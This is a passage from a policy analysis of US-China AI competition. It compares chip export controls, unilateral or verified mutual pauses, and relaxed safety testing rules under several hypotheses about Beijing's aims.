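| Chip controls aimed at civilian companies | Some help | Most help | Little help | Some help |
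| Lone American pause of a few weeks | Small cost | Small cost | Small cost | Small cost |
| Lone American pause of a year or more | Very risky | Risky | Less risky | Risky |
| Verified mutual pause | Helps if inspectors can find a secret project | Helps if Beijing restrains its companies | Helps, and is easiest to agree | Helps, but Beijing may want chips in return |
| Relaxed safety rules | Help only if the rules use up the lead | Help only if the rules use up the lead | Little help | Help only if the rules use up the lead |

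The military argument for chip controls does not depend on which hypothesis is right, but the case for controls meant to hold back civilian companies depends more on what those companies are doing. Such controls should work best in a company race, because laboratories then have to compete for scarce chips without state priority. If the priority is adoption, the controls mainly slow down businesses and public services.

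The controls also achieve less if ChinaTalk's Skeptic was right that investors lacked the conviction to pay for very large clusters, because those clusters would not have been built even without the controls.

If the United States paused alone, the length of the pause would matter more than which hypothesis about Beijing's aims is correct. A few weeks would fit within the estimated American lead, while a year or more would probably use it up. The hypotheses matter mainly for judging how dangerous it would be to fall behind, since a Chinese government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would be more threatening in the lead than one seeking to improve its manufacturing.

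A verified mutual pause depends least on guesses about Beijing's motives, because each side could rely on inspections. Which hypothesis is true still affects how hard a pause would be to negotiate and enforce. If adoption comes first, Beijing could accept limits on frontier training and keep spreading the models it already has. In a company race, it would have to control research that its rules on public release do not cover. In a state race, it would be most tempted to cheat, and a secret government project would be the hardest to inspect. Inspections would therefore be least reliable in the case where the United States most needed them, which is a good reason to test them before relying on them. Offering to negotiate would have little downside in any of the four cases.

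Relaxing safety rules has the narrowest justification. It helps only if the rules delay American AI development by more than the United States can spare and the time saved is worth the added risk. Suppose that testing delays the release of every American model by a month while research continues. The delays do not accumulate, so a six-month lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there, and the lead in research hardly changes. Even a state race would be a poor reason to drop such a rule. A rule that halved the pace of research would erase the same lead in a year, and the decision to keep it would depend much more on what Beijing was doing.
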